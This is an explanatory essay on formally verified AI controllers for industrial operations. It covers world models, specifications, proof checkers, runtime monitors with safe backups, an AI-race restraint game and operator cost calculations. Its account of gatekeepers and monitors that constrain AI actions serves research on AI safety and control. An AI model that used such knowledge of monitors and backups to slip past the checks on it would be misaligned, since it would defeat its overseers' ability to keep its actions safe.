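# Formally verified AI in industry: what it could earn and what the formal models cost

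## What is a formally verified AI controller, and why might it pay?

A formally verified AI controller is a decision-making system that runs a physical operation, such as a power grid, a warehouse or a drug production line, and comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a stated safety requirement. Engineers have proved properties of small programs and simple control laws for decades. The newer proposal is to require such proofs for controllers that learn their behaviour from data, and to keep AI out of operations where a mistake can injure people or cause large financial losses until it has one. Proponents predict that once the proof exists, operators will want these controllers for commercial reasons, and no law will have to require them.

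*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gives the approach its general definition. A guaranteed-safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of the AI's environment, including what is uncertain about it. The specification states precisely what the system must or must not cause. The verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification within the world model, and in the strongest case it produces a certificate that a small, trusted program can check. Under this definition, the specification should also reflect society's view of acceptable risk, and the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, conservatively where possible.

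### The three parts in a cold store

Take a warehouse for frozen food. The room must stay at or below −18 °C, and a compressor keeps it there. Electricity prices move through the day, so the operator can save money by over-cooling the room at night and letting it drift upwards during the expensive hours. A learned controller might do this very well, and might also, one hot afternoon, let the room drift too far. (The figures below are illustrative.)

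The world model here can be crude. With the compressor off, the room warms by at most 0.2 °C in ten minutes, and with the compressor at full power, it cools by at least 0.1 °C in ten minutes. Both bounds hold in any weather and however often the staff leave the doors open, so the model assigns no probability to door openings. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend handling human behaviour in general this way, by describing a set of things people might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Where good statistics exist, say on how often compressors fail, the model can use probabilities.

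The specification is that the room never rises above −18 °C.

The certificate relies on one rule added to the controller. Every ten minutes the controller reads the temperature, and if the room is warmer than −18.2 °C, the compressor must run at full power until the next reading. Otherwise the learned network decides. Suppose the room is at or below −18 °C at some reading. If it is also at or below −18.2 °C, ten minutes with the compressor off cannot bring it above −18 °C. If it is between the two temperatures, the compressor runs and the room gets colder. Either way, the room is at or below −18 °C at the next reading, and by the same reasoning at every reading after that. This proof is complete without any analysis of the network.

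A real operation has thousands of interacting variables, so the proof is long and a computer has to find it. Checking a proof is routine, even though finding one can be extremely hard. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a proof checker. An opaque, untrusted AI can therefore search for the proof, and the checker will reject the result if the AI makes a mistake.

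Most practical specifications would set an upper limit on a probability. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme, gives the example of a limit on the chance that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. This comparison excludes losses that the controller had no part in, such as food that spoils in a regional power cut.

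Dalrymple builds a workflow around these parts and calls it a gatekeeper. It lets an AI act only after a checker has accepted its certificate. In the cold store, the workflow would run roughly as follows. AI systems help the refrigeration engineers write the model and the specification in a formal language, and the engineers audit both. A training process turns a large general-purpose AI model into a network that is easier to verify. Other AI systems search for the proof. If the checker rejects the certificate, the failure goes back into training as a counterexample. If the checker accepts it, the controller starts work.

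After the controller is deployed, a monitor keeps comparing the sensor readings with the world model. If the room ever warms by 0.3 °C in ten minutes, the model is wrong and a backup takes over. Switching off is not always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a moving self-driving car, and a cold store with a dead compressor also becomes unsafe, though more slowly. The operator can also deploy the controller for a week at a time and require a new certificate for the next week, which makes each proof easier because it covers less time.

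The natural backup for the cold store is an ordinary thermostat that runs the compressor at full power above −18.2 °C. The same proof shows that this thermostat meets the same specification under the same model, so the operator already had safety without the learned controller. Anything the learned controller earns comes from better choices below −18.2 °C, and the proof serves to make those choices acceptable to the operator.

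### What the proof establishes

The claim is that the controller satisfies the specification in every course of events the world model allows, or violates it with at most a stated probability. This is a much stronger guarantee than testing can offer. Dalrymple and colleagues consider an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening. They infer that the failure rate is probably below one per million miles (the 95% confidence bound is about three), and only under the same operating conditions. The inference no longer holds if other motorists start to drive more aggressively around such cars. The cold-store proof covers even sequences of weather and door openings that nobody has seen, as long as they stay within the two bounds.

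The proof covers only situations that the model describes. If a forklift jams the door open for an hour and the room warms by 0.5 °C in ten minutes, which is outside the model, the food may thaw even though the mathematics is correct. The proof also covers only the requirements in the specification, so a proof about temperature does not rule out a refrigerant leak that injures a worker. Finally, the machine in the plant can differ from what was verified. Dalrymple lists as a stretch goal the software that would turn a verified network into a running program with high assurance that the two match. Attackers have already broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware they run on.

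The calculation can include model error, the difference between the world model and the real system. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If a controller provably meets its specification within the model over n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the cold-store model has a one-in-100,000 chance of being wrong in any ten-minute step. The guarantee is then about 99% over a week (1,008 steps) but only about 59% over a year (52,560 steps), even though the proof within the model is sound. The true probability may be much higher, since a model error need not spoil the food. But ε has to come from measurement and engineering judgement, so the number an operator could show an insurer is partly an empirical estimate.

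Some critics argue that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, which a formal model just makes explicit. As a point about honesty, this seems right to me, or at least hard to dispute, but a formal model would still cost money.

Widening the warming bound from 0.2 °C to 0.5 °C, to allow for the jammed door, forces the compressor to run at full power whenever the room is above −18.5 °C. The store then uses more electricity and can adjust less to electricity prices, so a more cautious model reduces earnings. If a delivery of warm goods can heat the room faster than the compressor cools it, no certificate exists until the operator restricts deliveries or relaxes the specification.

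The strength of the guarantee also varies. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for a person to read and check. They say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above; a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is level 9. But their definition includes methods that converge on the right answer only with unlimited computation, and in 2024 Dalrymple widened his programme to accept level 7, where methods converge in this way but give no measure of how far they are from the right answer. A sound bound is much more useful to a regulator or an insurer than an estimate that would eventually become correct.

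### From open agencies to named industries

The economic argument grew out of a plan for AI safety. In December 2022, David Dalrymple (known online as davidad), who wrote the thesis and co-led the position paper, published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It sketched a way to use very capable AI to get humanity through the period in which unsafe AI could cause a catastrophe. The design separates three jobs that a single general agent would do internally: learning a model of the world and eliciting what people want, planning against that model, and acting in real time. It required a proof that held across a large class of world models at once, so that reality would plausibly be among them.

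The name came from the technologist Eric Drexler, who proposed in *The Open Agency Model* that AI take on large undertakings the way organisations do, with some systems suggesting plans, others criticising them, and others carrying out bounded tasks under a schedule and a budget. His examples were building a factory, deploying a communication system and developing a drug. He accepted that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for a narrow task such as driving a car.

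*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, published by Kolly and Segerie in April 2023 and proofread by davidad, is the plainest public account of the plan. Narrow agents would each work for a minute or so, within limits of time, space and role, under a high-level policy that might run for a week before review. That policy would still be almost a general intelligence. The account gives electricity grids as an early test case. Kolly and Segerie's first criticism was that training this way would be slow and expensive, and that the major laboratories would have to stop building larger models for a year or more. A sceptical reviewer, commenting beneath the account, doubted that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory by this method, and thought that such AI would have to manage about that much to be useful.

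By 2024 the proposal had shifted towards specific industries and towards covering its own costs. Dalrymple's conditions for the whole strategy to work included a minimum economic return during the development period. He worked for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research. It backs programmes that aim at large social and economic returns and would be unlikely to succeed without its money.

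### The chain of claims

The argument that operators will adopt verified controllers voluntarily is that unreliability keeps AI out of critical operations, a proof of safety removes that barrier, and the gain from using AI there is large.

One of Dalrymple's criteria for choosing applications was that unreliability should be a serious barrier to adopting automation in the field. Such fields surely exist, but operators also hold back for other reasons. The most mundane is that the baseline controller, meaning whatever runs the operation today, does the job well enough.

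A proof can remove the barrier only if the people who maintain the barrier accept it, and they have some reason to. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers in other safety-critical industries must already state the assumptions behind their safety figures, and regulators can challenge those assumptions. A formal world model suits this practice, and anyone can check a certificate without trusting the company that produced it. The regulator still has to judge, without help from the certificate, whether the model resembles the plant.

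Dalrymple aimed for a demonstration in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds in present value. His candidates included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and allocating 5G radio capacity, but he offered no measurements for them. He also asked for fields with settled science, no extreme sensitivity to initial conditions, and an existing controller to compare against. Those conditions make a proof feasible, but a field that is easy to model for a proof is usually also easy to model for an optimiser. Operations research, which uses mathematical optimisation to plan schedules, routes, stocks and dispatch, has already had decades to make the easy savings in such fields.

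Adoption then depends on cost. Dalrymple and colleagues expect operators and developers to spread it over many systems, because a developer who relies on testing must pay for a new round with each new AI system, whereas a finished specification and a scalable verification method can be reused for the next system at much lower marginal cost. A second cold store of the same design could reuse nearly everything except the two warming and cooling figures. This argument is strong for a chain of two hundred similar warehouses but much weaker for a one-of-a-kind chemical plant.

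### The three objections

Dalrymple organised his programme around three objections, each of which grants the one before it for the sake of argument.

Some people think nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. Dalrymple planned to address this with a tool that would let experts who are not mathematicians, such as specialists in power grids or epidemics, write and refine models and specifications of their own systems. It would be accompanied by a language and a checker for proofs.

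Others accept that specification may be possible but say that a provably safe AI could not compete economically. To answer them, the programme was meant to produce a learned controller for a complex and important system, with verified bounds on its probability of failure, that beat uncertified alternatives on both performance and resilience. Dalrymple would have accepted a result in simulation. That would show that verification need not reduce performance, but a world model can match a simulator exactly, so the result might show little of the performance lost to caution about model error.

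The remaining objection is that even if such systems worked, nobody would use them, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. To answer it, Dalrymple required that an organisation keep a verified system in production. The commercial prediction depends on whether this objection holds, and the programme changed course in 2025 before it had an answer. A better theorem would not provide one, because an operator has to choose to pay for the verified controller over the mainstream AI product and the thermostat already on the wall.

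## How much would verified AI have to earn?

An operator will pay for a verified controller if it earns more than it costs. In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple asked instead how much guaranteed-safe AI would have to earn across the whole economy before rival developers of the most powerful AI would agree to use nothing else for a number of years. His answer was more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI, over a period shorter than 15 years. Verified AI could meet this requirement and still lose money at a particular plant, so the operator needs a separate calculation.

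### Two developers choose

Dalrymple's calculation is a game between two identical players, who could be companies or states. Each chooses once between restraint and mainstream AI. A restrained player uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, until those systems have made the world resilient enough to rogue AI that the restriction can end. One player wins the race, but an accident may leave both with a payoff of 0. Winning with mainstream AI is worth 1 if there is no accident.

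Restraint lasts T years. During those years a player earns only a fraction α0 of what unrestricted AI would have earned. This fraction is the interim value share. After T years the player earns the full amount. To add up income from different years, Dalrymple uses a discount factor γ, which is the value today of £1 that arrives in a year. Restraint is then worth a fraction α of unrestricted AI's total value:

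α = α0(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

The formula treats AI as a constant income that never ends. The first T years account for 1 − γ^T of its present value, and later years for the remaining γ^T. A restrained player receives a fraction α0 of the early value and all of the later value. Dalrymple took his discount rate, 5.33% a year, from the US federal funds rate. For a successful programme, he assumed T = 10 years and α0 = 16.9%. The first ten years then account for 40.5% of the value, so α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66.

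His other parameters are:

- The chance of an accident is 50% if the winner uses mainstream AI and 0.6% if the winner uses a safe design.
- A restrained player has a 5% chance of beating a mainstream one. Two players who make the same choice each have a 50% chance.
- The loser of a mainstream race that ends without an accident keeps 10% of the winner's value. The loser of a restrained race keeps at least 99%, because Dalrymple assumes that a safe design would be a multilateral project.

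These numbers are enough to rebuild his payoffs.

If both players are restrained, the winner gets 0.663 and the loser 0.657. They average 0.660, which is still about 0.66 after multiplying by the 99.4% chance of no accident. If both use mainstream AI, they average 0.55 without an accident, and the 50% accident risk halves that to 0.28. A player who uses mainstream AI against a restrained rival wins 95% of the time and avoids an accident in half of those wins, which is worth 0.475. The 5% of cases where it loses add about 0.03, for a total of 0.51. The restrained rival gets 0.03 from its rare wins and 0.05 from its losses, for a total of 0.08.

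| Own choice | Rival restrained | Rival mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A player who expects its rival to be restrained does better by being restrained too (0.66 against 0.51). Mutual restraint is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by switching alone.

### The interim value that restraint needs

How low could the earnings fall before mutual restraint broke down? (The thresholds from here on, and the variations on Dalrymple's assumptions, are this text's own arithmetic.)

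Against a restrained rival, restraint is worth 0.989α and mainstream AI is worth 0.475 + 0.049α, so restraint is the better choice when α is at least 0.505. The threshold is close to one half because a player who chooses mainstream AI while the rival is restrained almost certainly wins, and then has an even chance of an accident. Setting α to 0.505 in the formula and solving for α0 gives the interim value share needed for each length of restraint.

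| Years of restraint | Share of value that arrives afterwards | Interim value share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | none |
| 15 | 46% | about 9% |
| 20 | 35% | about 23% |
| 30 | 21% | about 37% |

Mutual restraint would be an equilibrium for about the first 13 years even if guaranteed-safe AI earned nothing. Earnings during the truce would only help it last longer than that. If they reached 50.5% of unrestricted AI's value, a truce of any length would hold.

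The figures of 5% and 15 years are therefore roughly right but slightly inconsistent, because an interim share of 5% supports about 14 years of restraint and 15 years needs 9%. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, Dalrymple said restraint could be sustained for about 12 years with discounting of around 5%, which is within these limits.

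The thesis also charts how the game changes with T and α0. Dalrymple puts current expectations at 30 years of research and an interim share of 3%, which leaves the players in deadlock, where both prefer a race to a truce. After a successful programme, he puts them at 13 years and 6%. With 13 years and the original 3%, α is about 0.52 and a truce can hold, but with 30 years and 6%, α is about 0.26 and the players remain in deadlock. So the strategic case depends far more on how quickly the safe systems can finish their job than on how much they earn along the way.

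### Why earnings alone do not secure restraint

Mutual use of mainstream AI is an equilibrium as well. A player who expects its rival to race gets 0.28 by racing and 0.08 by holding back. Raising α0 barely increases the payoff from holding back, because a player who is restrained alone usually loses the race and never collects the benefits of its safe design. Even at α0 = 100%, where restraint sacrifices no earnings, a player who holds back alone gets only 0.10, so no level of earnings removes this equilibrium.

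Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each settle for a hare if they doubt the other. With Dalrymple's payoffs for a successful programme, restraint is a player's better choice only if it thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to show restraint too. At the 13 years and 6% that people would expect after a successful programme, the player has to be 87% sure. If restraint cost nothing, 28% would be enough. Higher earnings make the truce easier to reach by reducing how much trust the players need.

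In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Dalrymple said a stable truce would require a large economic upside and a way for each side to know that the others were following the same path. The players would also all have to know the stakes, and know that the others knew them. He thought the leaders of the frontier laboratories had this common knowledge, but many other decision-makers in the laboratories and governments did not. He proposed that AI chips check whether a computation complies with an agreement, so that rivals would not have to trust each other's claims.

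None of this had happened by May 2026. That month, the second thesis of Dalrymple's programme, issued under a new director, Nora Ammann, described timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow as less likely and left out the game.

### How much depends on the assumptions

**Accident risk.** Dalrymple chose 50% as a "minimally confident" figure rather than estimating it from evidence. When there are two possible outcomes and no agreed way to assign probabilities, 50% minimises the largest possible distance from the right probability. That may be a reasonable way to express ignorance, but players act on their own beliefs, and many would put the risk much lower. With 10 years of restraint and his interim value share of 16.9%, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if players put the risk above about 34%. If they put it at 15%, the interim value share needs to be about 65%, and at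 10% it needs to be about 78%.

Other modellers assume lower risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which argues that self-interest could push countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, puts the chance that the winner of a race avoids catastrophe at 85%. In the repeated game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn twice as much per round as two safe ones. The safe players earn more in total only if the maximum accumulated accident risk exceeds about 13%. Even then, players are tempted to develop unsafely in every round.

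Dalrymple used the federal funds rate as the discount rate, to reflect how large flows of capital value future returns. That rate is close to risk-free, and a company in a technology race may want a far higher return. At 10% a year, the truce lasts about 7 years without interim earnings, and a ten-year truce needs an interim share of about 20%, slightly more than his 16.9%. A government that cares about the distant future might discount at 1%, in which case the truce could last nearly 70 years without interim earnings.

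He also tested different accident risks at this 1% rate. At low risk the game is a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by racing whatever the other does. By this report's calculation, it becomes a stag hunt at a risk of about 9%, and restraint is always best above about 90%. So a player who doubts the 50% figure can still accept the conclusion if it is patient enough, but an impatient player would have to expect a fairly high risk of an accident.

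The players in Dalrymple's game are identical, but real developers are not equally far ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* models a frontrunner and a laggard, whose chances of winning depend on the gap in capability and on how uncertain the technology is. A similar change to Dalrymple's game can remove the race equilibrium. Suppose the leader would win 80% of the time if both sides made the same choice, and 60% of the time if it alone held back. With his other parameters, the leader then prefers restraint even if the laggard races. The laggard, expecting the leader to hold back, prefers restraint too.

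A lead that large would be unusual, and laggards may not behave as calculated. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that players who fell behind turned to unsafe development.

Trust is harder to maintain with more developers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which any number of competitors choose how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning, and each cut encourages the others to cut too. As a rough extension of Dalrymple's game, suppose there are five developers and cooperation fails if any one of them races. If the payoffs stay the same, each developer must think every other one about 87% likely to hold back, compared with 57% in the original game.

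**Shared benefits.** The thesis gives little attention to its assumption that the loser of a restrained race keeps 99% of the winner's value, though its results depend heavily on it. Two restrained players receive 0.66 each, while two mainstream players would average only 0.55 each even if accidents never happened, so the model makes restraint jointly better even with no safety benefit. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that its own version of the game becomes a deadlock at very low accident risk if winning brings more than losing costs. The sharing rule prevents this in Dalrymple's game at his preferred point.

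If the loser of a restrained race kept half of the winner's value, a ten-year truce would need an interim share of about 16%, just under his 16.9%. If the loser kept a tenth, as in a mainstream race, the truce would need about 70%. Some benefits of AI, such as new medicines, spread to everyone, but profits and military power do not spread by themselves.

States may also care about being ahead for its own sake. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each player a payoff equal to its own capability minus some fraction of its rival's, and concludes that competition drives safety down to the minimum viable level. If we subtract a fraction of the rival's payoff from each of Dalrymple's payoffs, mutual restraint stops being an equilibrium once that fraction reaches about a quarter. A rivalry between major powers could easily be that strong.

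Another difficulty concerns α0. Dalrymple told the Future of Life Institute that only a minority of economically valuable work could be defined in enough detail for this approach, or would be worth defining, and gave 15% of the economy as an illustration. An interim share of 16.9% would then require verified AI to earn about as much as unrestricted AI would in nearly all of the work it covers. That leaves no room for the earnings an operator loses by making a model more cautious.

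### One operator's accounts

An operator does not have to consider what rival laboratories will do. It compares the verified controller with the baseline controller, and the comparison is an ordinary investment calculation:

Net present value = Σ (S + L − M) / (1 + r)^t − C, summed over years t = 1 to N

S is the yearly saving over the baseline. L is the yearly value of avoided losses, meaning the cost of accidents and stoppages multiplied by the reduction in their probability. M is the yearly upkeep, including monitoring and new proofs when the plant changes. C is the up-front cost of the world model, the specification and the proof. N is the number of years of use, and r is the operator's discount rate. The investment pays off if the result is above zero.

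A hypothetical company spends £500m a year running a network of plants. A verified controller would cut this by 1%, or £5m a year, and cost £1m a year in upkeep. The model, specification and proof would cost £15m at the start. The company expects to use the controller for 10 years, discounts at 5% and assigns no value to avoided losses. The net gain of £4m a year over 10 years is worth £30.9m today, or £15.9m after the up-front cost.

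| Case | Yearly gain after upkeep | Net present value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% saving, starts at once | £4.0m | +£15.9m |
| 1% saving, starts three years late | £4.0m | +£11.7m |
| 1% saving, starts three years late, retired in year ten anyway | £4.0m | +£5.0m |
| 0.5% saving, starts at once | £1.5m | −£3.4m |

The result is most sensitive to the saving. Halving it turns a comfortable profit into a loss, because the upkeep and up-front cost stay the same. The project breaks even at a saving of about 0.59% of the bill. A three-year delay costs £4.2m if the company still gets ten years of use afterwards, but £10.9m if something better would replace the controller in year ten regardless, because the company then loses three of the ten years of use.

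Size also matters, because modelling a small plant may take nearly as much work as modelling a large one. At these costs and a 1% saving, the annual bill has to be at least £294m for the project to be worthwhile. A company with a £50m bill would save £0.5m a year but spend £1m a year on upkeep.

The company also has to commit money before it knows whether anyone can find a proof. If it spends the full £15m and the attempt fails, it has nothing to deploy. At a 1% saving, the project is worth starting only if the chance of success is above about 49%. Splitting the work into stages would lower the required chance of success, since the company could stop if a cheap model showed that a certificate was unlikely.

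Avoided losses can make a marginal investment worthwhile. At a 0.5% saving, the company needs them to be worth another £0.44m a year. If an accident would cost £50m, a verified controller that cut its yearly probability from 1% to 0.1% would be enough. But the company has to measure the reduction against its existing controller, so a plant whose conventional safety system already prevents nearly all such accidents would gain little, however strong the new proof is.

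The comparison changes if an uncertified AI product is also available. Suppose it saves 1.2%, because it isn't limited by a cautious model, and costs £3m to install and £1m a year to maintain. It would be worth £35.6m, or £19.7m more than the verified controller. The company would choose the verified controller only if it expected the uncertified product to cause at least about £2.6m a year in extra losses, roughly one £50m accident every 20 years. If a regulator or insurer ruled out the uncertified product, the company would again compare the verified controller with its baseline, and much of the demand for the proof would come from the regulator's or insurer's requirement.

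Dalrymple's targets for the programme were much larger than one company's gain. He looked for applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and told the Future of Life Institute that he was aiming for about £1bn a year from each example problem. At a 1% saving, £1bn a year would take operations that cost £100bn a year to run, equivalent to 200 companies like the invented one. If each company built its own model and proof, together they would spend £3bn up front.

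If later sites could adapt the first site's model and proof for £3m, the break-even saving would fall from 0.59% to about 0.28%.

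## What can it add to the control software already in use?

In the industries that Dalrymple names, existing controllers are often good. Planners rely on operations research, and many plants use model predictive control to adjust the process minute by minute. Both come with guarantees, so a verified controller has to offer a stronger guarantee or make better decisions.

### What optimisation software already proves

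Planning problems usually mix quantities that vary smoothly, such as a power station's output, with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to start the station. Mixed-integer optimisation handles both. An engineer writes the cost as a formula and the limits as constraints, and a solver looks for the cheapest plan that respects every constraint. The solver can't try every plan, because 171 power stations have about 3 × 10⁵¹ combinations of on and off for a single hour. Most solvers therefore use a method called branch and bound, which rules out whole groups of plans at once.

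In an invented example, two power stations must supply 100 MW for one hour. Station A can produce up to 80 MW at £20 per MWh, plus £800 an hour to keep running. Station B can produce up to 60 MW at £32 per MWh, plus £300 an hour to keep running. The solver starts with an easier problem in which a station may be partly on. The cheapest plan then has A fully on and B one-third on, and costs £3,140. That plan can't be run, because a real station is either on or off, but no real plan can cost less, because the easier problem also allows every real plan.

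Suppose the solver then finds a real plan with both stations on, which costs £3,340. Without knowing the best plan, the solver can establish that this one costs at most £200, or about 6%, more. To close the gap, it splits the problem into two cases. If B is off, A cannot meet the demand. If B is on, even the easier problem has a minimum cost of £3,340. So the plan it found is optimal.

The optimality gap is the distance between the best plan found and the lower bound. The operator chooses a tolerance, say 1%, and the solver stops when the gap falls below it. The lower bounds amount to a proof that a small program could check. Dalrymple lists branch-and-bound certificates among the kinds of evidence his proof checker might accept.

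The constraints can also express safety. Grid operators commonly require the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component, a rule called the N-1 criterion. A calculation called security-constrained optimal power flow finds the cheapest output for each station under this rule. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi (2026), in *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation*, put the number of constraints at about 23 million for a grid with 2,000 buses (the points where lines, stations and loads connect). A plan that meets them all already satisfies a formal safety specification relative to a formal model, without AI.

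### How model predictive control keeps its limits

In model predictive control, the controller reads the state of the plant, uses a model to work out the best sequence of actions over the next few steps, carries out only the first action, and then starts again from new readings. *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2019), a study of car-following systems, calls this method the state of the art in practical real-time optimal control. The method needs a fairly powerful computer on site, because the optimisation has to finish before each action is due.

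Ordinary model predictive control keeps the plant within its limits only if the plant behaves as predicted. Robust model predictive control keeps it within those limits for every disturbance in a stated set. In one common design, the engineer tightens the limits along the plan by as much as the disturbances could push the plant off course, and requires the plan to end in a region where a simple, known controller can hold the plant within its limits indefinitely. If a plan that meets these conditions exists now, one will also exist at the next step, whatever disturbance from the set occurs in between. The limits therefore hold at every later step, by the same kind of step-by-step argument as in the cold store.

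*Deep Model Predictive Optimization* (Sacks, Rana and colleagues, 2023) lists poor models, short planning horizons and approximations that save computing time as weaknesses of model predictive control. The paper adds that even with a perfect model and plenty of computing power, the optimisation can get stuck on a plan that is better than similar plans but far from the best.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy (a rule that picks an action for each state) by trial and error, avoids some of this because it doesn't need a model in advance and a trained network can choose an action very quickly. But as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) explains, reinforcement learning typically discourages constraint violations with a large penalty during training, so they can still happen. A learned controller therefore starts with a weaker guarantee than robust control provides,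 and certification has to supply what is missing.

### Three ways to certify a learned controller

**Barrier certificates.** A barrier certificate is a function B that gives each state x a number and meets these conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every state where the system may start.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 at the next state x′, for every disturbance the model allows.

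A system that starts where B ≤ 0 stays there, so it never reaches an unsafe state. The proof holds only if the last condition is true at every state where B ≤ 0, so checking a sample of states is not enough.

**Reach-avoid supermartingales.** Sometimes disturbances are random and a small risk is acceptable. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for this case. It shows that the system reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p. The certificate is a function V that is never negative and meets these conditions:

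- V ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- V ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- At every state outside the target where V ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is lower than V now by at least some fixed amount.

For p = 99%, V has to be at least 100 at unsafe states. By a theorem in probability, a quantity that is never negative and falls on average has at most a 1% chance of ever growing a hundredfold. The steady average fall also keeps the system from running forever without reaching the target.

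Žikelić and colleagues trained the policy and V together as neural networks and tested the method on three nonlinear control tasks. The method can also check an existing policy or repair one that fails. The usual way to check such conditions everywhere is to divide the states into small cells and bound how much the functions can change within each. With 100 divisions per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion.

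A third approach leaves the learned controller unproven and checks its actions as it runs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the standard design, the Simplex architecture, which combines an untrusted controller with a monitor, a safe backup controller and logic that switches between the two controllers. The backup must be able to keep the system safe when it takes over in any state within some known region, under every disturbance in the model. The switch must happen before the system can leave that region. The monitor, the switching logic and the backup all need proofs.

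*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for a proven backup by checking at run time. Before each action, the system checks that a specific backup plan would still be safe afterward. If the check succeeds, the system stores the plan and acts. Otherwise it follows the plan it stored last. In the paper's case studies, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. Dalrymple adds that the backup should take over if the check runs out of time, so a slow check reduces performance but not safety.

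### A reservoir with a safe rule

Let x be the level of a reservoir in centimetres above or below its target. Each hour, a pump changes the level by u, which is at most 2 in either direction, and unpredictable inflow and demand change it by w, which is at most 1 in either direction:

x′ = x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 2 and |w| ≤ 1

The specification requires the level to stay within ±10 of the target. The shield, a filter on the controller's actions, permits only those with |x + u| ≤ 9, so the next level is at most 9 + 1 = 10 from the target. A permitted action always exists. At x = 10, for example, the pump can lower the level by anything from 1 to 2. If the pump could move the level by only 0.5 an hour, the shield would have no action to permit at x = 10, and no other controller could guarantee the limit either.

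As in the cold store, the proof does not depend on the learned policy, because B(x) = |x| − 10 is a barrier certificate for any policy behind the shield.

Robust model predictive control applies the same rule, since its tightened limit for the first step is exactly |x + u| ≤ 9. Any action with |x + u| > 9 lets some permitted w push the level past 10, so no controller with the guarantee could allow an action that the rule forbids. A learned policy under this rule therefore has the same guarantee as a robust controller and the same actions to choose from, so it can gain only by choosing better among them.

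Suppose the level starts at 0 and inflow raises it by 1 cm an hour for 20 hours. Pumping costs £1 per centimetre in the first ten hours and £5 in the last ten. A controller that looks only one hour ahead does nothing until the level reaches 10 cm, then has to pump 1 cm an hour at the high price, which costs £50. A controller that anticipates the price rise pumps 1 cm an hour while it is cheap, then lets the level rise from 0 to 10 cm. This costs £10, and both controllers obey the shield at every step.

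A learned policy might learn the £10 plan from experience, even without forecasts of prices or inflow. A predictive controller also finds it if it has those forecasts and plans far enough ahead. Which earns more depends on forecast quality and available computing time, and the proof affects neither.

### How large a network can a verifier check?

Without a shield, a verifier has to prove something about the network itself, and the annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition is a good guide to what verifiers can do. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets. The winning tool,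 α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

The largest network in 2026 had 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It classifies images, and the verifier checks whether small changes to the pixels of one particular image could change its label. A controller needs a much broader proof, because its certificate must hold over the whole range of states it may meet, and the networks in controller tasks were tiny. In one set of tasks, the verifier must prove that a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor, moving in two dimensions, stable across a region of states, and the network has 275 parameters. Another set covers barrier-style certificates for systems described by two to six numbers, with networks of about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. There the verifier must show that the certificate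 excludes every unsafe state and that the system never leaves the certified region.

Two kinds of network fall between these extremes. Networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, and power-flow networks have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters. In the power-flow tasks, the verifier must determine whether a network's worst violation of the grid's limits stays within a tolerance as demand varies around a known case.

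The α,β-CROWN team reported in 2025 that a new technique more than halved the time needed to verify stability certificates. The difficulty of verification doesn't depend on parameter count alone. One of the 2026 organisers ran 60,000 checks on six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5% of all the checks did not finish, compared with 14% of those on one network.

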